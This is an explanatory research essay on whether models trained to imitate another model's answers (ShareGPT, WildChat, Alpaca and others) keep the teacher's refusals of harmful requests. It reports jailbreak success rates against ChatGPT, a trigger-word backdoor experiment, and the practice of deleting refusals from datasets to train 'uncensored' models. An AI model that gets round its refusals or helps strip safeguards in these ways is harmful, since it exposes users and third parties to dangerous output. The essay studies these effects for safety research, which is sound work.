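# Missing harmful and adversarial prompts in datasets used to imitate AI models

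## How a student learns from a teacher's answers, and what it cannot learn from them

Developers often train a language model, the student, on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. The training data consists of prompts paired with the teacher's answers. It is an imitation dataset if the people who collect it do not work for the teacher's developer and so know the teacher only by its replies. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) calls this practice model imitation. The paper distinguishes it from distillation in the older sense, where the trainer knows the teacher's architecture and training data and can usually see the probability the teacher gives to each possible next word. A company that trains a small model on its own large one has all of this information, and the practice is called in-house distillation.

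An imitation dataset might contain the prompt "Where can I shoot a good photo?" with a list of scenic spots as the answer. It might also contain "How do I shoot someone?", which the teacher should answer with a refusal, a reply that declines all or part of the request. Kim and Kim (2026) use this pair of questions in *Refuse without Refusal* to show how alike a harmless and a harmful prompt can look. A model that also refuses the photography question shows over-refusal.

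A harmful prompt is a request that the teacher's developer wants the model to refuse or answer only in part. Dual-use prompts, common in biology and computer security, have both legitimate and dangerous uses. For example, defenders and attackers both ask how a piece of malware hides itself. Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals, for instance as lines in a play. A dataset's prompt mix is the kinds of prompts it contains and the share of each. Coverage is the number of prompts of a given kind that the dataset contains along with the teacher's own answers to them. A smaller share of a larger dataset can give more coverage, since half a percent of a million prompts is 5,000 examples and five percent of a thousand is 50.

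### What the training objective constrains

Every student starts from an existing model. A base model has learned only to continue text, most of it from the web. An instruct model is a base model with further training as an assistant, which usually includes some training to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning takes either of them, supplies a prompt and the opening words of the teacher's answer, and adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's actual next word becomes more probable. It does this for every word of every answer (strictly, for every token, which may be a fragment of a word). If the student gives the right word a probability of 0.02, that word costs −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Once the probability has risen to 0.8, the cost is about 0.2. The costs of all the words in an answer y to a prompt x add up to −log p_student(y|x), and training minimises the average:

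average of −log p_student(y|x), with x ~ q and y ~ p_teacher(·|x)

Here q is the collector's distribution over prompts, which gives the chance that any particular prompt ends up in the dataset. For a single prompt, the average over the teacher's answers splits into two parts. One is the entropy of those answers, which the student cannot change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two give every answer the same probability. Summing over prompts gives:

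Σ_x q(x) · [entropy of the teacher's answers to x + divergence of the student from the teacher on x]

When q(x) is zero, the divergence between student and teacher on prompt x does not affect the training loss. If the dataset contains only photography questions, a student that matches the teacher on all of them minimizes the loss, even if it also explains how to commit burglary to anyone who asks.

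Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, write out the same objective and remark that it encodes no constraint that would preserve safety. That is true of their data, but the cause is the choice of prompts in q rather than the formula. If the answers included refusals, the same average would push a student towards refusing. For prompts outside q, the student's behaviour depends on its starting weights and on how the training generalises. The same weights produce answers about photography and about weapons, so training on photography can also change the answers about weapons. The objective doesn't determine the direction or size of that change.

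The training objective also does not determine how much coverage of harmful prompts is enough. If a share ε of the prompts is harmful, the objective equals (1 − ε) times the average loss on harmless prompts plus ε times the average loss on harmful ones. A student with enough capacity and unlimited training would minimise both parts, whether ε is 0.3 or 0.0003. Real training uses a finite sample and stops early, so ε matters in practice, but only experiments can show how much.

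Gudibande and colleagues found the expected pattern when they tested factual knowledge. After they trained LLaMA 13B, a base model from Meta, on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers, its score on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, fell from 20 to 15. Training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of that test raised the score to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a student can fail to learn a teacher's refusals when its training data contains none of them. The researchers trained teachers to behave normally on ordinary prompts and to refuse any prompt containing a trigger, such as the string "BadMagic". The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Students then trained on either the teachers' answers to 3,000 ordinary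 questions or 3,000 number sequences the teachers had produced. Neither set contained any triggered refusals. The students refused 1.7% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 2.2% for the same models before training.

By contrast, students that learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word, instead of only its text, refused 20% of triggered prompts on average and 85.5% in the highest case, again without seeing an example of the behaviour. The trigger in the highest case was made of common words, such as "name" and "many", that also appear in the training questions, so its prompts partly resembled those in q. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the probabilities contain information that is missing from any single written answer. Outside collectors rarely get these probabilities, but in-house distillers always can. In-house distillers can also use on-policy distillation,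 in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each word.

Most of these experiments ran only once per setting. A more serious limit is that nothing in a model's earlier training links the password "BadMagic" to refusal, so the experiments isolate the effect of zero coverage. With real harmful prompts, a model could also have learned to refuse from its earlier training, since the web is full of opinions about subjects such as burglary.

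### How coverage goes missing

The simplest reason for a gap in a dataset is that nobody gave the teacher that kind of prompt. Collectors take prompts from conversations that users chose to post, as on the website ShareGPT, or have a model write them, as for the Alpaca dataset, or reuse existing question sets, as Jahan and Sun did with public collections of medical questions. There is no particular reason for prompts from these sources to include a request for a nerve agent.

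Sometimes the collector does send a harmful prompt, but the refusal never reaches the dataset. *WizardLM* (2023) describes a method in which ChatGPT rewrites simple instructions into harder ones and a filter discards failed rewrites, including any whose answer contains "sorry" and is under 80 words. The filter is meant to catch instructions that are too difficult, but it would also remove a short, polite refusal. In other cases the provider blocks the prompt, which leaves the collector nothing to record. *An LLM's Apology* (2025), a test of how well models write excuses for cancelling plans, had to drop four items to run on OpenAI's o1-mini, including one about a couple's massage that a filter flagged as sexual content. That was an evaluation, but a collector of training data would have had the same gap. In Jahan and Sun's account, the collector sees only the text that survives the provider's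 moderation.

A harmful prompt that reaches the dataset with an answer nobody should copy is a more awkward problem than a missing prompt. A jailbreak may have worked, so the recorded answer is harmful. Or the provider may have passed a suspicious request to another model, whose reply is then recorded as the teacher's. Anyone who counted harmful prompts would find plenty and conclude the dataset was well supplied, even though the training objective rewarded the student for complying with them or for imitating the wrong model.

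It is hard to say how often this happens in imitation datasets. The nearest evidence comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They looked for existing safety data in red-team conversations, in which people deliberately provoke a model, but the model's replies were often generic and contained no reasonable refusal. So the researchers kept 2,000 of the questions and had GPT-3.5-turbo write new answers. When asked for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house, it apologised, said that it could not give information that goes against the law, and offered help with something legal.

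### Where a student's refusals can come from

If a student refuses to explain burglary, the refusal may come from similar refusals in its imitation data, or from two other possible sources that both predate the teacher's answers.

One of them is pretraining, the long first stage in which a base model learns to continue text, although researchers used to assume that it played no part. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states that base models do not refuse harmful requests, yet reports that harmful prompts already trigger in them the same internal signal that controls refusal in chat models. A tester commenting on *base llms refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Pythia 12B, a base model whose training text predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests, though it often produced nonsense. When a short description of a polite assistant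 preceded the request, it refused all of them, in a fair number of cases by claiming to be incapable. Newer base models may also have learned ChatGPT's refusals from the web.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, report that the same base model can refuse or comply depending on the first few words of its answer, and they link those openings to different kinds of training text. If so, harmless training data could weaken refusals just by changing how a student begins its replies.

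Some developers deliberately put refusals into pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports how often base models, before any fine-tuning, answered a set of jailbreak prompts harmfully. The rate was 2.92% for a model whose pretraining text included regular reflections on safety, 1.01% for a variant of the method, and 9.89% for a comparable model without the reflections.

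The other early source is safety training in the starting model. A student that begins as an instruct model starts with the refusals its developer trained into it, and imitation can preserve them, weaken them or replace them with the teacher's.

A student's refusal rate therefore means little by itself. Suppose a student refuses 40% of harmful prompts and its teacher refuses 90%. If the student's starting model refused 10%, its refusal rate rose by 30 percentage points, whatever the cause. If the starting model refused 70%, training weakened safeguards that were already there, which a comparison with the teacher alone would not show. A fair test gives the same prompts to the student, the teacher and the student's starting model, as Jahan and Sun do.

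Even that comparison leaves open whether imitation caused the damage, since fine-tuning can disturb refusals whoever wrote the answers. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) include a useful control, a student trained on the reference answers in the same dataset with no teacher involved. Any damage that also appears in this student is hard to blame on imitation. Such tests are not routine. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of students concentrate on whether they kept the teacher's abilities and leave out whether they kept its safety behaviour.

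Researchers mostly score the answers with a moderation classifier, a program that labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully. Lower is safer, but a model that refuses everything or produces nonsense gets a perfect score, so careful studies add a test of over-refusal such as XSTest, which contains both clearly unsafe requests and safe ones in similar language.

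### The claim and its two rivals

Students may lack their teachers' safeguards because the imitation data lacked the prompts that trigger them. If so, students trained on few or no such prompts should handle harmful prompts no better than their starting models did, and adding the teacher's refusals to the data should make them behave more like the teacher. The password experiment fits this explanation well, though its setup is artificial.

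One rival hypothesis is that a student needs only a few examples to learn to refuse harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues report that LLaMA became substantially safer when about 3% of its training data, a few hundred demonstrations, were safety examples. A large collection of real conversations could easily contain a few hundred refusals by accident. If that is enough, a low share of harmful prompts would not explain a student's unsafe answers, and only a near-total absence of such prompts could. However, Bianchi and colleagues tested direct requests, not jailbreaks, so a few hundred examples might be plenty for "How do I break into a house?" and far too few for the same question disguised by a jailbreak.

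The other rival explanation is that behaviour passes through harmless data, so a student may pick up a teacher's behaviour even from a dataset with no harmful prompts. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained students on correct answers to ordinary reasoning questions, with no harmful requests or refusals. The students' choices between an employer's goals and human welfare still shifted towards those of whichever teacher had written the answers.

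In the same study in which the password refusals failed to transfer, Mansurov and colleagues found that knowledge could transfer in a similar way. A small student trained only on number sequences from a teacher that had practised on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, raised its score on unseen questions from 50.0% to 56.3%. With number sequences from a teacher that had no such practice, the score fell to 47.4%. They explain that a broad property of the teacher leaves traces in everything it writes, while a conditional one appears only when its condition is met. If they are right, whether a student can learn refusals from harmless data depends on whether refusal is more like a broad property or a conditional one. Refusal is conditional by design, since the model should refuse only harmful requests, but it may also rest on a general disposition to avoid harm that affects other answers.

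## ShareGPT and later collections of users' conversations

Some people ask chatbots for harmful things, so a dataset of real conversations will contain harmful prompts even if its collector never looked for any. How many it contains depends on who the users were and whether they expected anyone else to read their conversations.

### How collectors obtained the conversations

ShareGPT was a website where ChatGPT users could publish a conversation and share the link. *Vicuna* (2023) announced a chatbot of that name from LMSYS, a group of university researchers. The group collected about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations through public interfaces, converted the pages to plain text and filtered out "some inappropriate or low-quality samples". It then fine-tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT's side of the conversations. LMSYS did not plan to release the data, so the copies in circulation come from other people.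 *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* accompanies one of them, a set of 52,000 conversations that later grew to 90,000. Its makers scraped the conversations before ShareGPT's interface shut down.

People usually publish a conversation because they think something in it is worth showing. They seldom share a polite refusal to explain burglary, although they might share a successful jailbreak.

LMSYS also put Vicuna online for the public and ran Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) presents a million conversations that visitors to the two sites had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors did not register, and the researchers deliberately left the data unfiltered. Most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models, which can include trying to make them misbehave. *How User-AI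 Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), an analysis of the 777,453 English conversations, reports that such sessions "front-load adversarial and explicit prompts".

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two chatbots that people could use for free in exchange for their conversations. One ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, and the researchers hosted both on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Users did not need an account, but before typing anything they had to accept a notice about data collection and then confirm, in a second window, that their conversations might be published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the service collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that requires registration.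 Links to the service also spread through Reddit forums, which may have brought in more users from those communities.

The newest of the four collections again uses links that users published themselves. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for web addresses in the format that ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude give to shared chats. They recovered 142,808 conversations, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. They argue that people behave better when they know researchers are recording them, and that links shared after the fact avoid this effect. They concede that such links introduce another bias, since users probably share only what they consider appropriate or valuable.

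WildChat has by far the most harmful prompts of the four collections, even though it showed users a consent notice. Anonymity and free access evidently encouraged such prompts more than the notice discouraged them.

### How many harmful prompts the collections hold

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on WildChat and five other datasets, and Yan and colleagues later ran it on ShareChat. In the table, a turn is one prompt with its answer, and each count is the flagged share multiplied by the number of turns.

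| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Turns | User turns flagged | Approximate count | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | a language model | 52,000 | 0.01% | 5 | 0.02% |
| Dolly | human experts | 15,000 | 0.00% | 0 | 0.04% |
| Open Assistant | crowdsourced contributors | 108,000 | 0.53% | 570 | 0.45% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who published a link | 330,000 | 0.16% | 530 | 0.28% |
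| LMSYS-Chat-1M | visitors trying out models | 2.02 million | 3.08% | 62,000 | 4.12% |
| WildChat | anonymous users of a free service | 2.64 million | 6.05% | 160,000 | 5.18% |
| ShareChat | users of five assistants who published a link | 660,000 | 2.9% | 19,000 | 3.2% |

The share of prompts that are flagged is 38 times as high in WildChat as in ShareGPT. WildChat is also eight times as large, so it has about 300 times as many flagged prompts. ShareGPT's 530 flagged prompts far outnumber Alpaca's five. They are similar in number to the few hundred safety examples in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, but their share of the training data is only about a twentieth as large.

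The LMSYS-Chat-1M figure is the least certain, because Zhao and colleagues checked only 1,000 examples from it. At about two turns per conversation, 3.08% is roughly 60 flagged turns, and a count that small could easily be off by a quarter in either direction by chance. The true number of flagged turns in the dataset could therefore be anywhere from about 47,000 to 78,000, or outside that range if the flagged turns were concentrated in a few conversations.

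ShareGPT and ShareChat both consist of conversations that users chose to publish, but OpenAI's classifier flagged only 0.16% of user turns in ShareGPT, compared with 2.8% in ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations. Whoever prepared the ShareGPT copy may have cleaned it first, as LMSYS did with its own copy. OpenAI may also have revised the classifier between the two measurements, or people may have become less careful about what they share. Nobody seems to have run the same version of the classifier on raw data from both, so the low share in ShareGPT cannot be attributed solely to users' choices about what to publish.

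A student's coverage also depends on which teacher gave the answers. By the same multiplication, ShareChat contains about 15,000 flagged prompts to ChatGPT, 2,100 to Grok, 1,400 to Gemini and 320 to Perplexity. Claude has only 946 conversations and about 115 flagged prompts, so a collector who wanted to copy its handling of harmful requests from these links would have very few examples. WildChat also mixes teachers, since its answers come from six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

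Zhao and colleagues report that 88.51% of the user turns the classifier flags in WildChat are sexual, which leaves about 18,000 flagged turns of other kinds, such as violence, hate and harassment. An appendix to the same paper lists 5.93% of all turns as sexual. That would be 98% of the 6.05% flagged and would leave only about 3,000 of other kinds. The paper does not reconcile the two figures. For ShareGPT, the appendix lists 0.08% as sexual, about half of the flagged share, so about 260 flagged prompts would be about something else.

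Sexual prompts still provide some coverage, since OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to refuse many of them. But a student model that learns to refuse requests for explicit stories may not have learned to refuse a request for a nerve agent. The counts cannot show whether refusal generalises from one to the other.

### What a moderation classifier misses

Human reviewers found many more harmful prompts than OpenAI's classifier did. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a random sample of first prompts from the Vicuna demo, recorded over two weeks in the spring of 2023. A tool first set aside prompts that were very unlikely to be toxic, and four of the researchers labelled the rest. Of the 10,166 prompts in the final set, 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks. OpenAI's classifier caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts and 10.5% of the jailbreaks, though 84.3% of its flags were correct.

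These two rates allow a rough correction. The classifier's flags equal the true number of toxic prompts times 0.117 divided by 0.843, so the true number is about seven times the number of flags. For ShareGPT, that gives about 3,800 toxic prompts instead of 530. But the same correction would make an implausible 44% of WildChat's turns toxic, so the ratio clearly does not hold for every dataset. Lin and colleagues' sample may also understate how many toxic prompts the classifier catches. LMSYS used the same tool to screen out inappropriate inputs to the demo, so the most obvious cases may never have reached the sample. It seems safest to treat 530 as too low and 3,800 as a high guess.

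Zhao and colleagues also ran Detoxify, an open-source classifier, on WildChat. It flagged 8.12% of user turns, while OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05%. Both flagged 3.73% of turns and at least one flagged 10.46%, so they agreed on little more than a third of the turns that either had flagged. When the researchers read turns that only one classifier had flagged, they found that most were toxic. The disagreement therefore comes largely from each classifier missing toxic turns that the other catches.

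Dual-use questions are the largest gap. Zhao and colleagues report five categories for OpenAI's classifier: harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Detoxify flags insults, obscenity, threats and similar content. A polite question about how a virus becomes more transmissible, or how malware avoids detection, contains none of these. A dataset with thousands of such questions would look the same in the table as one with none, so the table doesn't measure coverage of biology or computer security.

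Classifiers can miss even plainly violent requests. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* shows several that an earlier version of OpenAI's classifier did not flag as harmful, including one that asks the model to continue a plan for killing a neighbour. Conversations can be harder to classify than single prompts, because a later message such as "go on" looks innocent without the request before it.

A classifier may also flag acceptable content, such as a violent scene in a story that ChatGPT was right to write. This matters for WildChat because 61.9% of a sample of its English conversations were requests for creative writing or other help with writing. Flagged turns are therefore only an approximate guide to which prompts are harmful.

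Zhao and colleagues use the word "coverage" in a different sense, for how well a model trained on one dataset predicts the users' prompts in another. They measured this by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B, a later base model from Meta, on one dataset at a time. Training on WildChat gave the best predictions for ShareGPT and Open Assistant, apart from training on those datasets themselves. This is good evidence that WildChat is varied, but it does not fill the gap, because the score is an average and so is weak evidence about rare kinds of prompt. If 0.16% of prompts were twice as hard to predict as the rest, the average would rise by only 0.16%.

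### When the recorded answer is a failure

Counts of harmful prompts don't show how the teacher model responded. Zhao and colleagues identified the seven jailbreak texts that appeared most often in WildChat, many of them exact copies of texts circulating online, and checked whether either classifier flagged ChatGPT's reply. By that measure, the texts' success rates ranged from 16% to 71%. Weighting these rates by how often users sent each text gives about 5,100 successes in 9,845 attempts, or slightly over half. At most 1,300 users sent these texts, well under 1% of the total.

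This success measure has the same weaknesses as the classifiers it relies on. It misses dangerous advice in neutral language, and it could count a refusal as a success if the refusal repeats offensive words from the prompt. But an error of a few percentage points would not change the conclusion that ChatGPT often failed on these prompts.

Supervised fine-tuning does not account for that. The best-fitting student also complies about 71% of the time with the text that worked 71% of the time. These nearly 10,000 turns are the kind of adversarial examples that ShareGPT may lack, but a student that learned from them perfectly would copy ChatGPT's weakness to those texts along with its refusals.

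The date of collection matters for the same reason. In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged a larger share of ChatGPT's answers in WildChat than of users' prompts. The share of flagged answers then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues mainly attribute to an update that OpenAI released on 27 June. Imitation data from that spring therefore comes from a more permissive teacher than data from the autumn, even if users asked for the same things. Zhao and colleagues trained their student model, WildLlama, on conversations up to 16 July 2023, so most of its examples predate the update.

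ShareChat shows a similar connection between prompts and answers. On each of the five assistants, conversations with more toxic user messages tended to have more toxic replies, with a rank correlation between 0.45 and 0.66 (1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no relation). An assistant that answered every offensive message with a mild refusal would show a much weaker correlation. Some of the correlation may be harmless, since a user who asks for help with a crude joke will get crude words back.

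### What students of ShareGPT inherited

The most direct evidence about students comes from Gudibande and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. Their dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 English conversations from ShareGPT, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels.

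Training on more of this data did not improve scores on tests of knowledge, coding or problem-solving, and sometimes lowered them. The student models improved only on tasks that the data covered heavily, as they did on Natural Questions after targeted training. If the same was true of refusal, they should have learned very little about it from a few hundred flagged prompts among 330,000 turns.

Yet the students became less toxic as the amount of imitation data grew. The researchers had them continue sentence openings from the web, taken from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations with Perspective, a Google tool that rates text for rudeness and abuse. According to the researchers, toxicity fell because the student "learns to abstain in a similar fashion to ChatGPT". They treat refusal as part of the teacher's style, which the students copied better than anything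 else. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also gave a list 13% of the time, and the student with the most data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time.

That explanation is plausible, since a refusal often begins with a stock phrase, which is easier to copy than the facts behind a correct answer. But the toxicity score does not show that it is right, because almost every answer in ShareGPT-Mix is courteous, whatever the question. A student that learned only ChatGPT's manner would continue an offensive sentence more politely and earn a better score without having refused anything. It could also explain politely how to make a poison, and Perspective would give the answer a low toxicity score. In Lin and colleagues' test, Perspective detected 2.7% of the toxic prompts and 1.2% of the jailbreaks. Those were users' messages,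 not models' answers, but the results suggest that Perspective misses much of the harm in mildly worded text.

Testing whether the student refuses harmful requests requires requests that it should refuse. Bianchi and colleagues offer anecdotal evidence, remarking that models trained on ShareGPT take over some of ChatGPT's guardrails and mentioning that Vicuna refuses to say how to kill someone. LMSYS was more cautious, warning in its announcement that Vicuna was not sufficiently optimised to guarantee safety, and it used OpenAI's classifier to screen inputs to the public demo. Lin and colleagues later found jailbreaks among the demo's prompts and reported that such prompts can make a chatbot ignore its policies, but they gave no success rate for Vicuna.

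The closest to a fair comparison is *base llms refuse too*, which tested three base models and a chat model built on each with 100 harmful instructions. One pair was LLaMA 7B and Vicuna 7B, so the post compares a student with its own starting model. An answer counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

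LLaMA, before any imitation, refused about half. The web text it was trained on predates ChatGPT, so it could not have learned these refusals from ChatGPT's answers. This makes it a cleaner case than the other two base models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. Readers of the post pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen 1.5's developers may have added synthetic data and instructions. The post does not give Vicuna's refusal rate in its text, but the three chat models averaged 90%, so Vicuna must have refused at least about 70%, even if the other two refused everything.

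Vicuna refused at least 20 percentage points more often than LLaMA, the model it started from. The difference may not be due to ShareGPT, because the two models got different prompts. Vicuna's normal prompt opens with a description of a helpful and polite assistant, which the experimenters removed for LLaMA to avoid giving the base model a hint. The same description was enough to make Pythia 12B refuse every harmful request, so it might account for the whole difference between Vicuna and LLaMA. Someone would have to test LLaMA with the description to find out.

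Vicuna's manner of refusing almost certainly came from ShareGPT, but the evidence that ShareGPT made refusals more frequent is weak. Vicuna gave long moral explanations, much as ChatGPT did at the time. LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, and some seemed to come from not understanding the request. All 100 instructions were direct requests, so the test did not cover jailbreaks or dual-use questions.

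Two later student models could have shown whether more coverage of harmful prompts helps. Zhao and colleagues trained WildLlama by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on WildChat with the code and settings used for Vicuna, so its data should have contained far more flagged prompts than Vicuna's. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* fine-tuned the same base model on 45,000 of its conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both teams scored their models on MT-bench, a set of tasks such as writing, coding and roleplay that GPT-4 grades. WildLlama scored 6.35 out of 10 against Vicuna's 6.13, and the *LMSYS-Chat-1M* model scored 6.03 against Vicuna's 6.17. These scores measure helpfulness. The teams could also have tested the models on a set of harmful requests in an afternoon, which would have given better evidence on the effect of coverage than anything available for ShareGPT alone.

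### Versions of ShareGPT without the refusals

Some developers did not want their models to learn ChatGPT's refusals, so they deleted them from imitation datasets and trained on what was left. Hartford argues in *Uncensored Models* that open models learn from ChatGPT's answers how and when to refuse, "like a big brother teaching little brother". Hartford removed refusals from the WizardLM dataset and says that others had already done the same with Vicuna's data. In the Hugging Face discussion *sharegpt dataset*, the user winglian pointed to a version of ShareGPT with fewer "as an AI model" replies and to a Vicuna-type model that other people had trained on an edition of it.

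In 2023, ChatGPT used phrases such as "as an AI model" in reply to plenty of harmless questions, for instance when someone asked for its opinion or for today's news. A student trained on ShareGPT therefore saw many more refusals and disclaimers than 530 harmful prompts could have produced. Those extra examples might have taught it to decline requests in general, which may have helped it refuse harmful ones, but they might equally have taught it to decline the wrong requests. Studies of ShareGPT have mostly reported the number of harmful prompts rather than the number of refusals.

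A good experiment would compare a student trained on the full data with one trained on the edited data, using the same starting model, the same settings and nearly the same prompts. The second student should refuse far less than the first if the refusals in ShareGPT taught the students to refuse, and about as often if the behavior came from LLaMA's pretraining. Both models have been trained, though they may no longer be available. Nobody seems to have published a safety test of them, so Hartford's argument appears to be untested.

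The results of such an experiment would also need careful interpretation, because deleting refusals leaves in the harmful prompts that the teacher answered. Suppose ChatGPT refused 300 of ShareGPT's 530 flagged prompts and answered the other 230. Deleting the refusals would leave 230 flagged prompts, all with compliant answers. If a student trained on this data became more dangerous, the cause could be the missing refusals or the remaining examples of compliance. Separating the two would require a third student trained on data without any of the 530 prompts.

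Filters meant to remove harmful material can remove the same refusals. *sharetrawl*, a newer collection of published chats that includes ShareChat's, contains offensive and harmful material, and its maintainers require anyone training on it to apply their own filtering and safety measures first. The easiest filter drops every conversation with a flagged prompt, as LMSYS may have done when it removed "inappropriate" samples from ShareGPT. This discards successful jailbreaks, but also the assistant's refusals. Companies that send their own users' prompts to another developer's model face the same choice. To keep the refusals, a filter would have to classify each answer separately from its prompt, and for dual-use questions it would have to be more accurate than the classifiers used for these counts.

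## Alpaca: prompts written by a model, and the effect of adding safety examples

A dataset collector who has no users to supply prompts can have a language model write them. Alpaca, the best-known dataset made this way, has 52,000 prompts, and OpenAI's classifier flagged about five of them. Alpaca is convenient for experiments because it has almost no harmful prompts or refusals, so researchers can add a known number of them and observe the effect.

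### How a model writes the prompts

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) describe the method behind Alpaca in *Self-Instruct*. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example, and put them in a pool. A program then draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and lists them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". The model continues the list from number nine.

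For each new instruction, the model then writes an example input and an output. If the task has a fixed set of possible answers, the model picks the answer first and writes an input to match, because writing the input first skews the inputs toward one answer. For a task about detecting grammar errors, for example, the model wrote mostly correct sentences.

A filter rejects any new instruction that scores 0.7 or more against one already in the pool on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. It also drops tasks that mention images or graphs, which a text model usually can't handle, and outputs that merely repeat the input. Wang and colleagues ran this loop on GPT-3, a base model without safety training, and got 52,445 instructions for about $600. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable.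 They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output rather than a separate teacher's.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used the method to train one model to imitate another. It kept the 175 seeds, simplified the procedure and replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model that already followed instructions. Generating both the tasks and the answers with text-davinci-003 cost under $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on them took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison on everyday tasks such as writing emails, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89 times.

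The announcement includes no comparable safety test. Taori and colleagues wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures and that the model was not ready for general use. They used OpenAI's moderation classifier to filter the public demo, and later closed the demo partly because their content filters were inadequate.

### Why so few of the prompts are harmful

The seeds are mostly ordinary requests, such as drawing up a trip budget or turning down a job offer. Some touch on harmful material, but one of these, for example, only asks the model to judge whether a Reddit thread contains hate speech. A model given a list of such tasks to continue will mostly write similar ones. The filter requires new wording but not new kinds of request. It would easily pass a request for help with a burglary, but the model would have to generate one first.

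Alpaca's seed prompts seem to explain its lack of harmful prompts better than the generator's safety training does. When Bianchi and colleagues needed harmful prompts to test their student models, they used the same generator, text-davinci-003, and a procedure much like Alpaca's, but with unsafe instructions as seeds. The model wrote more unsafe instructions, including a request for a list of ways to make money illegally. After checking and editing by hand, they had 100. They don't report how often the model refused to write such prompts, so its safety training may still have reduced the number it produced.

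Some newer datasets use no seeds. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a chat model such as Llama-3-Instruct writes a plausible user prompt if its input is only the marker that opens the user's turn. Its training data had prompts after that marker, so it continues with one. The researchers then had the model answer its own prompt. The Magpie-Air dataset has 3 million such pairs from the 8-billion-parameter model, and Magpie-Pro has 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter model.

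Xu and colleagues measured the harmful share with Llama-Guard-2, a moderation classifier from Meta. Its unsafe categories add up to 0.87% of Air and 0.65% of Pro. About 70% of that is "specialized advice", which covers financial, medical and legal advice and claims that something dangerous is safe. The other categories make up 0.24% of Air and 0.21% of Pro, or roughly 7,000 and 2,100 examples. Violent crime accounts for 0.001% of each dataset, about 30 examples in Air and 10 in Pro. These figures include harmful answers as well as harmful prompts and come from a different classifier, so they are not directly comparable with Alpaca's 0.01%.

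A few thousand examples could still be enough to teach refusal if the answers are refusals and stay in the data, but filtering may remove many of them. Xu and colleagues offer filtered versions of about 300,000 pairs. Most of these versions keep only the longest answers, and refusals tend to be short. Some also drop answers that a model trained to rate quality scores poorly, and the researchers list refusals among the low-quality answers this can remove. The filter in *WizardLM* had a similar side effect.

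### What a few hundred safety examples did

Bianchi and colleagues drew 20,000 instructions at random from a cleaned version of Alpaca. They then added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of the red-team questions that GPT-3.5-turbo had answered, mostly with refusals. Because Alpaca is mostly instructions, they also had GPT-3.5-turbo reword the questions as instructions. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, another open base model, by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

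The harmful test prompts included the 100 malicious instructions from text-davinci-003, 100 harmful questions from an Anthropic dataset, 178 instructions to write hateful claims, and 40 instructions on controversial subjects such as immigration. Another 100 were requests to justify something physically dangerous, such as blocking a car's exhaust pipe with a potato, and each had a safe counterpart. To test for over-refusal, the researchers used 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest.

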